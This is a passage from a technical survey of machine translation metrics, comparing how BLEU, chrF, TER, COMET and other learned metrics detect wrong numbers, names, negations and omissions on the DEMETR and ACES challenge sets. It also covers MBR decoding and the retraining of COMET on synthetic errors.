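Nearly all of the negation pairs insert a negation into an affirmative sentence, and only the rare sentences that were already negative lose one. The 91.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often a dropped "not" would be detected. The omission rows are a better guide, and their detection rates are much lower. BLEU detected between 62% and 74% of single missing verbs, nouns, subjects, adjectives and adverbs, and TER detected between 47% and 67%. The rate for a missing "not" would probably fall in these ranges, perhaps towards the top, since "not" has fewer synonyms than most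 verbs.

Deleting a verb made TER worse in only 46.8% of cases, the lowest figure in the table. If the verb didn't match the reference, deleting it usually leaves TER unchanged, as with "never" in the dosage example, or improves the score by removing a surplus word.

chrF does much better on omissions because it weighs recall more than precision, and because even a synonym usually shares some characters with the reference. It detected 97.5% of missing names. For a missing adjective or adverb, the seven string metrics in the study ranged from 54% (TER) to 84% (chrF).

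COMET detected nearly all the missing nouns, subjects and verbs, but this may be as much because the deletions broke the grammar as because they changed the meaning. Deleting the subject of one sentence left "His shows that the administration of hormones can accelerate", which is clearly wrong even without a reference translation. Prepositional phrases, adjectives and adverbs can usually be removed without breaking the sentence. Readers are least likely to notice such omissions, and COMET was also somewhat worse at detecting them. The difference was clearer for COMET-QE, which detected 98.4% of missing verbs and 97.3% of missing nouns, but only about 80% of missing prepositional phrases, adjectives and adverbs.

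### Numbers, where chrF beat COMET

chrF ordered 359 of the 372 number pairs correctly, BLEU 331, COMET 299 and TER 297. The gap between chrF and COMET is much too large to be chance.

String matching works well for numbers because translators have little freedom with them. A year or percentage normally appears in the same digits in the translation and the reference, so a wrong one breaks a match. The same is true of names, on which chrF (98.7%) and COMET (98.8%) scored almost the same. TER probably scored lower on both numbers and names partly because its default settings leave punctuation attached to words. With those settings, "1979," with a comma doesn't match "1979" without one, so an error in that number can leave the score unchanged.

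This was a weakness of COMET, not of learned metrics in general, and later studies examined it more closely. PRISM ordered all 372 pairs correctly, BERTScore 98.9% and BLEURT-20 98.7%, all better than chrF. COMET-QE ordered only 53.2% correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance. Anyone who replaced chrF with COMET in 2022 got a better metric for most critical errors but a worse one for dates, prices and doses.

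### How far the scores fall

To compare the sizes of the score drops, Karpinska and colleagues divided each drop by the drop for an empty translation. They averaged this sensitivity ratio, z, over all the pairs for each error, and reported the averages only for learned metrics.

The ratio does not follow harm, since critical errors do not have the highest values. For a wrong number, z ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 across the metrics. For a word that occurs four times in a row at the end of a sentence ("peninsula peninsula peninsula peninsula"), which the team classified as a minor error, it ranged from 0.086 to 0.72. Even the highest ratio for a wrong number was therefore below the lowest ratio for repetition. A single added word that changes the meaning ("power plants" for "plants") had ratios between 0.032 and 0.12.

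BERTScore has the same problem with formatting. Its ratio was 0.044 for wrong numbers and 0.067 for wrong gender, but 0.26 for spaces around the punctuation and 0.33 for a sentence in lower case. COMET-QE's ratio was 0.16 for negation and 0.41 for two neighbouring words in the wrong order.

Human raters presumably give low scores to a translation with four copies of a word, because it looks terrible, and some of these metrics are trained to predict human scores. That slightly justifies the metrics' scores here, but readers can easily ignore the extra copies, while they have no way to correct a wrong number.

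The ratio can exceed 1. With one metric, it reached 2.20 for unrelated or shuffled text, so that metric penalized such text more than twice as heavily as an empty translation.

The same calculation can be done for string metrics. In the dosage example, an empty translation scores almost zero on BLEU, so the tenfold overdose has a z of about 0.20. On chrF, its z is about 0.04.

For the whole dataset, the appendix of the paper allows a different estimate. It reports a t-test for each metric and each error, comparing the average score of the good translations with that of the faulty ones. For N pairs, the test statistic t converts into the size of the drop relative to how much scores ordinarily vary from sentence to sentence:

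drop / standard deviation = t × √(2/N)

A value of 1 means that the error lowers the average score by one standard deviation. (For TER, the table gives the rise.)

| Error | Severity | BLEU | chrF | TER | COMET | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word four times | minor | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Negation | critical | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.86 |
| Wrong number | critical | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
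| Wrong gender | critical | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| Wrong name | critical | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 2.33 |

BLEU changes by about the same amount, 0.3 standard deviations, for a repeated word, a negation, a wrong number or a wrong pronoun, as expected from a formula that gives every word the same weight. Putting the sentence in lower case changes it by 0.63, almost twice as much as negating it. TER changes more for the repeated word than for any critical error in the table, because three surplus words add three edits. chrF falls less when a sentence is negated (0.22) than when two neighbouring words are swapped (0.27).

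COMET and BLEURT-20 are much more sensitive to most of the critical errors, but they don't rank severity reliably either. Both scores drop more for the repeated word than for the negation. COMET's score barely changes for a wrong number, even though it scores the correct translation higher in 80% of those pairs.

The string metrics' drops are small by this measure partly because their scores vary so much even among good translations, one of which may share most of its words with the reference while another shares half. A low chrF score for a single sentence therefore mostly reflects its wording and is very weak evidence that someone has negated it. The estimate depends on this particular mix of sentences, so the values matter less than the order within each column.

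### A test that ignores the pairing

The t-test wrongly treats the good and faulty translations as two unrelated groups, although each faulty translation has its own good counterpart. This affects how to read the paper's appendix, because ordinary variation between sentences then hides small but consistent drops in score.

chrF ordered 99 of the 113 pairs with gender errors correctly, and COMET ordered 299 of the 372 pairs with wrong numbers correctly. The chance of doing either by guessing is far below one in a billion. Yet the test gives p-values of 0.28 for chrF and 0.46 for COMET, which would normally mean no detectable effect.

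Karpinska and colleagues use the test to support their remark that COMET-QE seems insensitive to changes of gender and number. The results support this for numbers, where COMET-QE got 198 of 372 pairs right, which is compatible with guessing. For gender it got 70 of 113 right, which is weak but probably better than chance (p is about 0.01 if one simply counts the pairs).

The gender set is also so small that one pair changes a metric's accuracy by almost a full percentage point, so BLEU's 84.1% could easily be 77% or 90% in a larger sample. BLEU, chrF and TER differ by only five pairs on gender, too few to rank them. The comparison with COMET is more reliable, since COMET got 109 pairs right.

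### English only, with one reference

DEMETR only contains translations into English, so its results may not carry over to other target languages. English marks gender mostly on pronouns. In Polish, past-tense verbs also change their endings with the gender of the subject, so a gender mistake can alter more of the sentence and give a string metric more to detect. Moghe (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, observes that most such test sets cover either few phenomena or few languages, and DEMETR has the second limitation, at least for target languages.

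Each sentence has only one reference. Karpinska and colleagues explain that they lacked time and that only BLEU accepts several references. The second reason is wrong, because TER has accepted several since Snover and colleagues introduced it. More references would probably have raised the string metrics' accuracy on antonyms, because the original word would have matched one of them more often, but the extra references could also have matched some of the errors.

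The texts are single sentences, mostly from news and other informative prose, so DEMETR leaves out errors that only show across sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person from the paragraph before. It also leaves out leaflets and contracts, where a wrong number does the most damage.

DEMETR uses only test sentences, so that metrics would be less likely to have seen them in training. This precaution works less well for metrics than for translation systems, because developers train metrics on WMT's ratings of translations of its test sets. Some learned metrics may therefore have had an advantage on the WMT half of the data, though not on the inserted errors, which were new.

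The learned metrics in DEMETR date from 2021 or earlier, before COMET-22, MetricX-25 and the LLM judges, so its published figures don't show how today's best metrics handle a wrong number. The formulas for BLEU, chrF and TER haven't changed since 2022, but the metrics' accuracy also depends on the translations. If a system paraphrased more freely than Google Translate did then, fewer words would match the reference, and BLEU and TER would miss more of the antonyms.

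## ACES: 68 kinds of accuracy error in 146 language pairs

DEMETR contains only translations into English, and nearly all its faulty translations are copies of the good one with a single change. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents a challenge set of 36,476 items that covers 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. In many items, the good and faulty translations differ a great deal in wording. The metrics tasks at WMT 2022 and WMT 2023 both used the set, and Moghe and colleagues bring together the results for 47 metrics, which do not include TER.

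On a summary scale from −29.1 to 29.1, BLEU scored −2.8, chrF 3.7 and the best learned metrics between 17 and 18. A control metric that gave random scores got −3.6. BLEU therefore looks barely better than guessing, even though it detected four in five critical errors in DEMETR. Most of the discrepancy arises because, in many ACES items, the faulty translation shares more words with the reference than the good one does.

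### One item at three levels of difficulty

Each item has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation may have other flaws, but not the error being tested. As in DEMETR, a metric passes only if it scores the good translation strictly higher.

Amrhein and colleagues made three versions of one item that starts from a Spanish sentence. The reference translation is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", and the error replaces "Madonna" with "Garza". The scores below use SacreBLEU's default settings.

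| Level | Good translation | Faulty translation | BLEU, good / faulty | chrF, good / faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | The good translation with "Garza" | 51.3 / 45.2 | 85.1 / 72.9 |
| 2 | As in level 1 | The reference with "Garza" | 51.3 / 80.0 | 85.1 / 87.1 |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | The reference with "Garza" | 8.9 / 80.0 | 53.1 / 87.1 |

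Level 1 is a minimal pair like those in DEMETR, and both metrics pass. At levels 2 and 3, the faulty version is a copy of the reference with the error added, rather than a copy of the good translation, and both metrics fail. The faulty version has 15 tokens and one wrong word in the middle, so its BLEU score is 80.0, the same as for the tenfold overdose. The good translation at level 3 shares eight words and two word pairs with the reference, but no sequences of three or more words.

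Amrhein and colleagues built the harder levels because they thought changing a number or name in an otherwise acceptable translation was too simple a test, since it covers only a small part of what a system might write.

### From items to a single score

For each kind of error, they count the items a metric orders correctly (C) and the rest (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

This Kendall-tau-like correlation is detection accuracy on another scale. A τ of 1 means the metric got every item right, 0 means it got half right, and −1 means it got none right. The share of correct items is therefore (τ + 1) / 2. The random control scored about −0.12 instead of 0 in most categories, presumably because some of its scores tied.

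The 68 kinds of error fall into ten categories. A category's τ is the average of the τ values for its kinds of error, so a kind with few items counts as much as one with a thousand.

| Category | Items | Weight | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 999 | 5 | "selection of child-friendly options" for "selection" |
| Omission | 999 | 5 | "column-shaped" missing from a description of a tornado |
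| Mistranslation | 24,457 | 5 | wrong names, numbers, dates, pronouns or word order |
| Overtranslation | 1,000 | 5 | "cinema verite" for "film" (too specific) |
| Undertranslation | 1,000 | 5 | "male offspring" for "son" (too general) |
| Untranslated | 1,300 | 1 | a word or the whole sentence still in the source language |
| Do not translate | 100 | 1 | the song title "The Toxic Waltz" put into German |
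| Real-world knowledge | 2,948 | 1 | "loved every bit of school" for "hated" |
| Wrong language | 2,000 | 1 | Catalan instead of Spanish |
| Punctuation | 1,673 | 0.1 | missing commas |

The summary figure, the ACES-Score, is a weighted sum of the categories' τ values. The weights 5, 1 and 0.1 come from the MQM scheme of Freitag and colleagues, but a category's weight only loosely reflects how harmful its errors are. Untranslated text counts as minor because software can find it easily, and real-world knowledge does because Amrhein and colleagues did not expect metrics to incorporate any. As a result, a category in which "loved" replaces "hated" has a fifth of the weight of one in which "male offspring" replaces "son".

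### Results for 2022 and 2023

The table gives τ for BLEU, chrF, the best reference-based metric of 2022 (an early version of MetricX), the top metric of 2023 (KG-BERTScore) and an LLM judge (GEMBA-MQM). Despite its name, KG-BERTScore is reference-free, and it combines BERTScore with a check that names in the source and the output correspond. The BLEU and chrF values are from 2022, and those from 2023 are almost identical.

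| Category | BLEU | chrF | MetricX, 2022 | KG-BERTScore, 2023 | GEMBA-MQM, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.748 | 0.642 | 0.395 | 0.538 | 0.037 |
| Omission | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.852 | 0.912 | 0.281 |
| Mistranslation | −0.229 | 0.162 | 0.545 | 0.585 | 0.153 |
| Overtranslation | −0.838 | −0.696 | 0.692 | 0.772 | 0.466 |
| Undertranslation | −0.856 | −0.592 | 0.376 | 0.606 | 0.276 |
| Untranslated | 0.353 | 0.781 | 0.722 | −0.206 | 0.094 |
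| Do not translate | 0.600 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.700 | 0.140 |
| Real-world knowledge | −0.768 | −0.294 | 0.740 | 0.594 | 0.268 |
| Wrong language | 0.661 | 0.691 | 0.521 | −0.307 | −0.150 |
| Punctuation | 0.638 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.654 | 0.015 |
| ACES-Score | −2.8 | 3.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 6.4 |

On omissions, chrF ordered 891 of the 999 items correctly, close to COMET-22's 902 in 2022 and well above BLEU's 717. On additions, BLEU ordered 873 correctly, chrF 820 and COMET-22 only 666. chrF's lower score on additions fits its emphasis on recall. The weakness of the learned metrics is more surprising. MetricX-23, which is strong on most other categories, ordered 486 of the additions correctly, slightly fewer than half. The faulty translation in these items is a fluent, complete sentence, while the good one translates a source from which a program has deleted a phrase. Perhaps some learned metrics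 score the fuller sentence higher.

String metrics also easily detect text in the wrong language, because it hardly matches the reference. But a copy of the whole source sentence matches the source perfectly, and some reference-free metrics almost always score it above the real translation.

COMET-22's ACES-Score fell from 16.4 in 2022 to 13.5 in 2023. Moghe and colleagues found that about 7% of the items gave different results in the two years even for unchanged metrics, and suspect that WMT's organisers processed quotation marks differently. That can't fully explain the fall, because on overtranslation COMET-22 dropped from 0.690 to 0.502 while BLEU and chrF scored the same in both years. The organisers probably ran a different version of COMET-22.

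### Why the LLM judges did badly

GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a GPT model to mark errors and their severity, scored 6.4, above chrF but far below the best learned metrics. Moghe and colleagues also prompted three language models to rate translations directly from 0 to 100. With a reference, an earlier GPT-based metric, GEMBA-DA, scored −0.02 on ACES, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-Alpaca model −13.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 −16.9. Without a reference, GEMBA-DA fell to −12.0. They conclude that these models do worse than string metrics, but GEMBA-DA with a reference scored above BLEU, though below chrF.

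Much of the problem was ties. GEMBA-DA used only seven different scores for the entire set, and every tie counts as a failure. A second measure in the same study suggests that GEMBA-MQM had this problem too. It averages the score differences and puts them on a common scale:

sensitivity = average of (score of good version − score of faulty version) / IQR

The interquartile range (IQR) is the spread of the middle half of the scores a metric gave to ordinary WMT translations. In 2023, GEMBA-MQM had a sensitivity of 1.13 for omissions and 1.57 for mistranslations, compared with 0.62 and 0.72 for COMETKiwi. A metric with a low τ but a high average difference probably gives many pairs the same score and separates the rest widely.

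All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to today's LLM judges.

The string metrics had small sensitivities. An omission lowered BLEU by 0.15 of its IQR and chrF by 0.22. Untranslated text lowered BLEU by 0.72 and chrF by 1.34. Both metrics typically scored an overtranslation higher than the correct translation, which gave negative sensitivities of −0.65 for BLEU and −0.25 for chrF.

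### When the faulty translation is closer to the reference

Each category below contains one kind of error, which makes the categories easy to compare. The percentages are the shares of items ordered correctly in 2022.

| Category | Faulty translation | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The good translation plus a phrase | 87% | 82% | 67% |
| Omission | The good translation minus a phrase | 72% | 89% | 90% |
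| Overtranslation | The reference with a noun made too specific | 8% | 15% | 85% |
| Undertranslation | The reference with a noun made too general | 7% | 20% | 77% |

In the last two rows, the good translation is a paraphrase of the reference. BLEU and chrF do far worse than guessing there because the wrong translation systematically overlaps more with the reference.

Some items in the mistranslation category contain this trap and others don't. In the lexical overlap items, the faulty version is a near-copy of the reference with two elements swapped. For example, it has a speaker visiting Zurich in 1932 and Oslo in 1936, while the reference has Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. In the unit items, the reference has "100 feet", the good translation has "30.5 metres" and the faulty one has "100 metres", which keeps the number from the reference.

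In the real-world knowledge category, by contrast, many items produce ties. For the reference "I hated every bit of school!", the good translation uses "loathed" and the faulty one uses "loved". Neither word is in the reference, so BLEU gives both translations the same score. The same happens when the two translations replace "dog" with "pet" and "labrador". BLEU's τ of −0.768 in this category is therefore probably due more to ties than to higher scores for the faulty translation. chrF rarely ties, and it ranked about 35% of the items correctly.

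### Is the trap fair?

There is a good case that the test is unfair to BLEU. For BLEU to make this mistake in practice, one system would have to reproduce the reference almost word for word and get a single noun wrong, while its competitor paraphrased freely. The test designer also controls the outcome. In the album example, the error stays the same, but BLEU goes from passing to failing by 71 points when the good translation strays further from the reference. The 7% detection rate therefore depends as much on the test items as on BLEU. Moghe and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that chrF's failure on these categories was to be expected.

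Some of the errors also hardly change the meaning. For over- and undertranslation, a program picked a random noun and replaced it using the first sense listed in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Amrhein and colleagues warn that this sense may not fit the sentence. Even when it does fit, the result can be awkward but accurate, as "Ted is John's male offspring" would be if Ted is John's son.

However, people use these metrics to compare differently worded translations, and two real systems almost never produce a minimal pair. A wrong translation can also match the reference better than a correct one without being an artificial near-copy of the reference, as one of the pronoun items shows. The English source is "I have a shopping bag; it is red." The German reference uses the feminine noun "Einkaufstüte", so "it" becomes "sie". The machine translation used an ordinary synonym, the masculine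 "Einkaufsbeutel", which requires "er". If it had used "sie" by mistake, it would have matched the reference better.

So the trap items do expose a real fault, namely that differences in wording can outweigh an error in meaning. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, and the ACES-Score gives them a great deal of influence. Over- and undertranslation make up 5% of the items but account for 10 of the 29.1 points. Without these two categories, the 2022 scores out of a possible 19.1 would be:

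| Metric | Full ACES-Score | Without over- and undertranslation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| MetricX, 2022 | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| COMET-22 | 16.4 | 10.3 |
| chrF | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| BLEU | −2.8 | 5.7 |

chrF would rise from 21st to 11th of the 24 metrics and be practically level with COMET-22. BLEU would still be among the weakest. Amrhein and colleagues themselves advise against ranking metrics by the ACES-Score alone, and this calculation is a strong reason to follow their advice.

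The same problem affects comparisons between languages. All the over- and undertranslation items are translations into English. Across all items translated into English, chrF's average τ was −0.047, against 0.554 for COMET-22. For translations out of English, chrF reached 0.392 and COMET-22 0.486, and chrF beat several learned metrics, including BLEURT-20 at 0.327. The two groups contain different errors, so these results do not establish that chrF works better on other target languages, but the into-English items do make chrF look especially bad.

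### Learned metrics fall for overlap too

Superficial similarity still affects metrics that use a language model. On the three-level items for names and numbers, the average τ of the learned metrics that use a reference fell much more steeply from level 1 to level 3 than that of the reference-free ones. Neither group did well on the lexical overlap items, where the average τ over both years was 0.05 with a reference and 0.24 without.

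A cleaner test uses real errors from translation systems. In one case, a system wrote "crumbs" instead of "claws" in a sentence about a bird of prey. Amrhein and colleagues corrected such errors in two ways, once with the word in the reference ("claws") and once with a synonym ("talons"). Both corrections are right and the error is the same, so a metric that measured meaning would do equally well on both. The table shows how much the average τ changed when the correction was a synonym.

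| Real error | Metrics with a reference | Reference-free metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated word | −0.22 | +0.04 |
| Overly literal translation | −0.32 | +0.12 |
| Untranslated word | −0.44 | +0.03 |

A change of −0.44 corresponds to 22 percentage points of accuracy. These averages leave out BLEU and chrF. BLEU ties on "talons" and "crumbs".

This is the best evidence in ACES on the fairness question. The errors are natural, the pairs differ in one place, and the overlap still has a large effect on scores, even for metrics that are supposed to no longer depend on it.

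### Neglect of the source

Many learned metrics receive the source sentence as well as the reference. To test whether they use it, Amrhein and colleagues wrote items in which only the source shows which translation is correct. In one item, the German "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin" makes clear that the baker is a woman, while the English reference, "The manager fired the baker", leaves the baker's gender open. The good translation has "the female baker" and the faulty one "the male baker". BLEU gives both translations the same score. chrF scores the faulty one higher because "male" is shorter than "female" and so adds fewer unmatched characters.

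The set contains such items for gender, for words with two senses and for "since", which can mean "because" or "from the time". BERTScore doesn't use the source, and its average τ was −0.001. Its choices weren't random, though. A metric that relies on a stereotype gets the items that fit the stereotype right and the opposite ones wrong, which brings the average τ close to zero. COMET-22 does use the source and averaged 0.333, but it showed a similar bias. For occupations stereotypically held by women, it was right on all 806 items about women and on only about 19% of the 806 items about men.

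The best reference-free metric in 2022, COMETKiwi, averaged 0.673. The pattern continued in 2023, when Moghe and colleagues found that MetricX-23 averaged 0.001 on these items and one of its reference-free versions averaged 0.643. These items are extreme cases because the reference is deliberately uninformative, but a human translator can easily produce such a reference when the target language doesn't mark a distinction that the source does.

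This limits how much switching from BLEU to a learned metric can help. If the reference lacks a piece of information, or if the faulty output resembles the reference, a learned metric that relies on the reference can make the same mistake as a string metric. Amrhein and colleagues recommend combining metrics with different strengths and giving more weight to the source sentence.

### Span-ACES: finding the error as well as penalizing it

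A metric can score the good translation higher for the wrong reason. Moghe and colleagues therefore extended ACES into Span-ACES, which marks the words that contain the error in every faulty translation. Software marked 34,514 of the items by comparing the faulty version with the good one or the reference, and people marked the rest. In a pilot on 100 items, four annotators chose exactly the same words for 82% of the marked errors.

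The test compares the words a metric marks as wrong with those annotated as wrong. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and counts only exact matches, so a metric that marks one word too many gets no credit for that error.

| Metric | F1 |
|---|---|
| COMET-22, using source and reference | 26.9 |
| COMET-22, using the reference only | 26.2 |
| COMET-22, using the source only | 4.0 |
| XCOMET-XL | 10.6 |
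| GEMBA-MQM | 8.7 |

COMET-22 wasn't designed to mark errors, so the team derived its marks from the similarity between each word's embedding and the embeddings of the source or reference. The near-total loss without the reference fits the other evidence that COMET-22 makes little use of the source.

XCOMET-XL is designed to mark errors. Its ordinary scores gave it an ACES-Score of 13.3, but scores calculated from the errors it marked, weighted by severity, gave it only 1.1. The metric's overall score evidently doesn't depend much on the errors it marks, so users can't rely on the marked words to explain a low score. For GEMBA-MQM, the same calculation gave 8.8, slightly better than its 6.4 at WMT, though the underlying GPT model may have changed between the two runs.

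### The WMT 2021 and DFKI challenge sets

ACES takes its paired format and τ formula from the WMT 2021 metrics task. The organisers of that task made faulty translations automatically, for example by replacing a word with its antonym, leaving out a word, changing a number or removing punctuation. To change a number, they edited an alternative translation and left the reference as it was, as in level 1 of the album item. Amrhein and colleagues report that most neural metrics handled the changed numbers well, so they added the harder levels.

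The challenge sets from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cover fewer language pairs than ACES but in more detail. The 2022 set has 19,347 items for German and English, covering more than 100 linguistic phenomena in 14 categories. In 2023 the DFKI team added more English–German items and a set for English–Russian. Moghe and colleagues regard many of the DFKI phenomena as complementary to their own in ACES and suggest that developers of metrics for German and English use both. ACES also has thousands of items for German and English, but it has fewer than a hundred for many of its other 145 pairs, which is too few to show how a metric handles any one kind of error in those pairs.

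## Wrong numbers and names, where string overlap can beat a learned metric

chrF fails most of the ACES items in which the faulty translation is a near-copy of the reference, but in DEMETR's minimal pairs it detected 96.5% of wrong numbers and COMET only 80.4%. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found the same weakness in COMET without planting any errors. They used a metric to pick one translation out of a hundred, then counted the wrong numbers in the winners. With one version of COMET, 16.6% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++.

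Training on planted errors has since partly fixed this weakness, and large language models now detect most planted wrong numbers. Smaller models are less reliable, and at least one is poor at detecting wrong units.

### Using the metric to pick a translation

A translation system normally outputs something close to its most probable wording, which it finds with a procedure called beam search. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is an alternative that uses a metric to make the choice. Amrhein and Sennrich trained one system for German to English and one for English to German, and then took these steps for each source sentence:

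1. The system produces 100 translations, drawing each next word at random according to its probabilities.
2. The metric scores one of these samples against every sample in the pool, as if each were a reference, and the program averages the scores.
3. After doing this for all the samples, the program keeps the one with the highest average.

The program picks the translation that the metric rates as most similar to the rest of the pool. Suppose 90 of the 100 samples have the right year and 10 have the same wrong year, and a mismatched year lowers the metric's score by d. A sample with the right year loses d in 10 comparisons, and one with the wrong year loses it in 90, so the wrong year lowers a sample's average score by 0.8d relative to the right one. If d is small, slightly better wording elsewhere in the sentence can outweigh this difference, and the program then picks a translation with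 the wrong year.

In one example, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. The translation picked with chrF++ had the right year, as presumably did most of the samples, but the one picked with COMET had 1980. In another example, the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

Amrhein and Sennrich ran the procedure on about 1,000 sentences in each direction from the WMT 2021 test sets. They used a script to compare the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, then checked every mismatch by hand, because "15:00" is a valid translation of "3 pm". For people's names, they computed an F1 score against the reference. A second human translation scored only 73.7 into English and 77.7 into German, so those scores are more realistic points of comparison than 100.

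| Method of choice | Wrong numbers | Name F1, into English | Name F1, into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The 2020 version learned from general ratings of translation quality, and the 2021 version was meant to predict MQM scores. The 2021 version did much worse on numbers. On names, the 2020 version matched BLEU for translations into English but scored eight points lower than BLEU for translations into German.

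The 16.6% overstates the problem for ordinary use, because COMET is meant to compare a translation with a human reference, not with another machine's sample. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead picked the sample closest to two human translations, the 2021 version's F1 for numbers into English rose from 82.4 to 91.4, level with BLEU (90.8) and chrF++ (91.9). Into German, it rose from 77.1 to 86.0, still well below BLEU (92.1) and chrF++ (93.6).

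Beam search also produced fewer number errors than any of the MBR methods, so a metric's scores on ordinary output are affected by fewer of them. But developers increasingly tune their systems to raise a metric's score, and if that metric barely penalizes wrong numbers, tuning does little to prevent them.

### A changed digit costs less than a changed noun

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the penalty directly by altering a number, a name or an ordinary noun in a translation. They added, deleted or replaced one character, or replaced the whole word or number. The table gives the average drop in score for beam search translations evaluated against two human references. The scales differ, so the drops can be compared only within each row.

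| Metric | Number | Name | Ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.54 | 4.87 | 3.59 |
| chrF++ | 2.38 | 3.87 | 2.83 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.068 | 0.123 | 0.360 |

Changing a letter in a noun lowers COMET's score about five times as much as changing a digit in a number. This comparison is a little unfair, because the noun becomes a visible misspelling while the number still looks normal. But the gap is about as large when both changes leave a real word or number. Replacing a whole noun lowered the score by 0.496 in translations into English and 0.509 in translations into German, while replacing a whole number lowered it by 0.111 and 0.079.

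Harmless rewording can change COMET's score more than a wrong number does. With the 100 samples as references, swapping one number for another lowered the score by 0.064 for translation into English and 0.040 for translation into German. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. So COMET has a version of the string metrics' problem with synonyms, at least for numbers.

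Amrhein and Sennrich write that BLEU and chrF++ are more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in nouns. Their figures support this for BLEU, though its low figure for nouns is partly due to ties. But chrF++ penalized changes in numbers slightly less than changes in nouns, probably because numbers are short and changing one breaks fewer character sequences. String metrics treat numbers like any other word, while COMET treats them as less important.

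### Why a language model can miss a digit

One possible cause is that wrong numbers are rare in the rated translations COMET learned from. Amrhein and Sennrich also suspect a deeper cause, that the language model inside COMET gives different numbers very similar embeddings. Such a model learns a word's embedding from the words around it, and 50 and 500 appear in much the same contexts, such as "take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg". Character matching doesn't use embeddings, so it counts the extra zero as a mismatch.

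*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. It tested 13 models that turn sentences into embeddings, using questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The right answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. Accuracy on four-digit integers was at chance. This task is harder than a metric's, because it requires recognising that 20 is more than 15, while a metric only has to detect that 20 and 5 are different.

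Similar embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore also compares embeddings and it ordered 98.9% of DEMETR's number pairs correctly. BERTScore may do better than COMET because it matches individual words, so a wrong number lowers the score a little but fairly consistently. COMET first condenses each sentence into a single vector, so one wrong digit can easily have little effect on the score.

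BLEU and chrF penalize a correct translation that has "fifteen" where the reference has "15". Their advantage over learned metrics on numbers therefore depends on both translators writing numbers the same way, which is usual for years and doses but less so for small quantities and times of day.

### Training COMET on planted errors

If COMET misses wrong numbers and names because they are rare in its training data, adding more examples should fix the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich took rated translations between English and German from WMT, changed a number or name in each, and lowered its rating by a fixed penalty, measured in standard deviations of the human ratings. They added about 61,000 of these to the 640,000 original examples and retrained the 2020 version of COMET three times, with a different penalty each time.

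| Penalty in training | Average drop for a changed number | For a changed noun |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.068 | 0.360 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.362 |
| 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.511 |
| 0.8 | 0.657 | 0.540 |

The largest penalty made COMET almost ten times as sensitive to numbers, and its agreement with human rankings of systems hardly changed. Replacing a single digit with another still lowered the score less than the same change to a noun. In the MBR test, number F1 rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. Larger shares of planted errors brought no further improvement.

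For translation into English, the retrained COMET beat chrF++ on numbers (92.7 against 91.2), though not BLEU (93.9). Amrhein and Sennrich are slightly too pessimistic in concluding that retraining isn't enough to remove the weakness and that the retrained metric still can't beat the string metrics. The tenfold increase in sensitivity also suggests that COMET already had the information about digits, but that the training ratings gave it little weight.

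Random digit changes can produce implausible numbers. *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (Alves, Rei and colleagues, 2022) describes SMAUG, a program that makes more natural errors. It finds a number in a sentence, hides it, and has a multilingual language model fill the gap. It discards the result if the model restores the original number or if the count of numbers in the sentence changes. It replaces names in much the same way, and an optional check rejects replacements that differ from the original by fewer than five characters, since these may only be spelling variants.

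Alves and colleagues also used SMAUG to build a challenge set with 147 wrong numbers and 98 wrong names, among other errors, in translations between English and Portuguese and from Spanish into English. BLEU and chrF performed worst on it because the faulty translations are near-copies of the reference, as in the harder ACES items. So chrF is better than COMET at detecting wrong numbers in minimal pairs, but worse on this set.

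The older learned metrics, COMET-20 and BLEURT-20, also did poorly on numbers and names. Those submitted to WMT in 2022 were much better, but the ones that use a reference were still weakest on numbers. Reference-free metrics did better, as they did on the near-copies in ACES, and KG-BERTScore was almost perfect.

### Adding BLEU and chrF to COMET

Another approach is to give COMET the string overlap directly. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, tried this in three ways:

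- A weighted average of the three metrics' standardized scores. The weights that worked best on development data were 93% for COMET, 4.5% for chrF and 2.5% for BLEU.
- The BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs to COMET, which then learns how much to rely on them.
- A tag on each piece of a word in the translation, marking it OK or BAD according to whether it matches the reference in a TER-style alignment.

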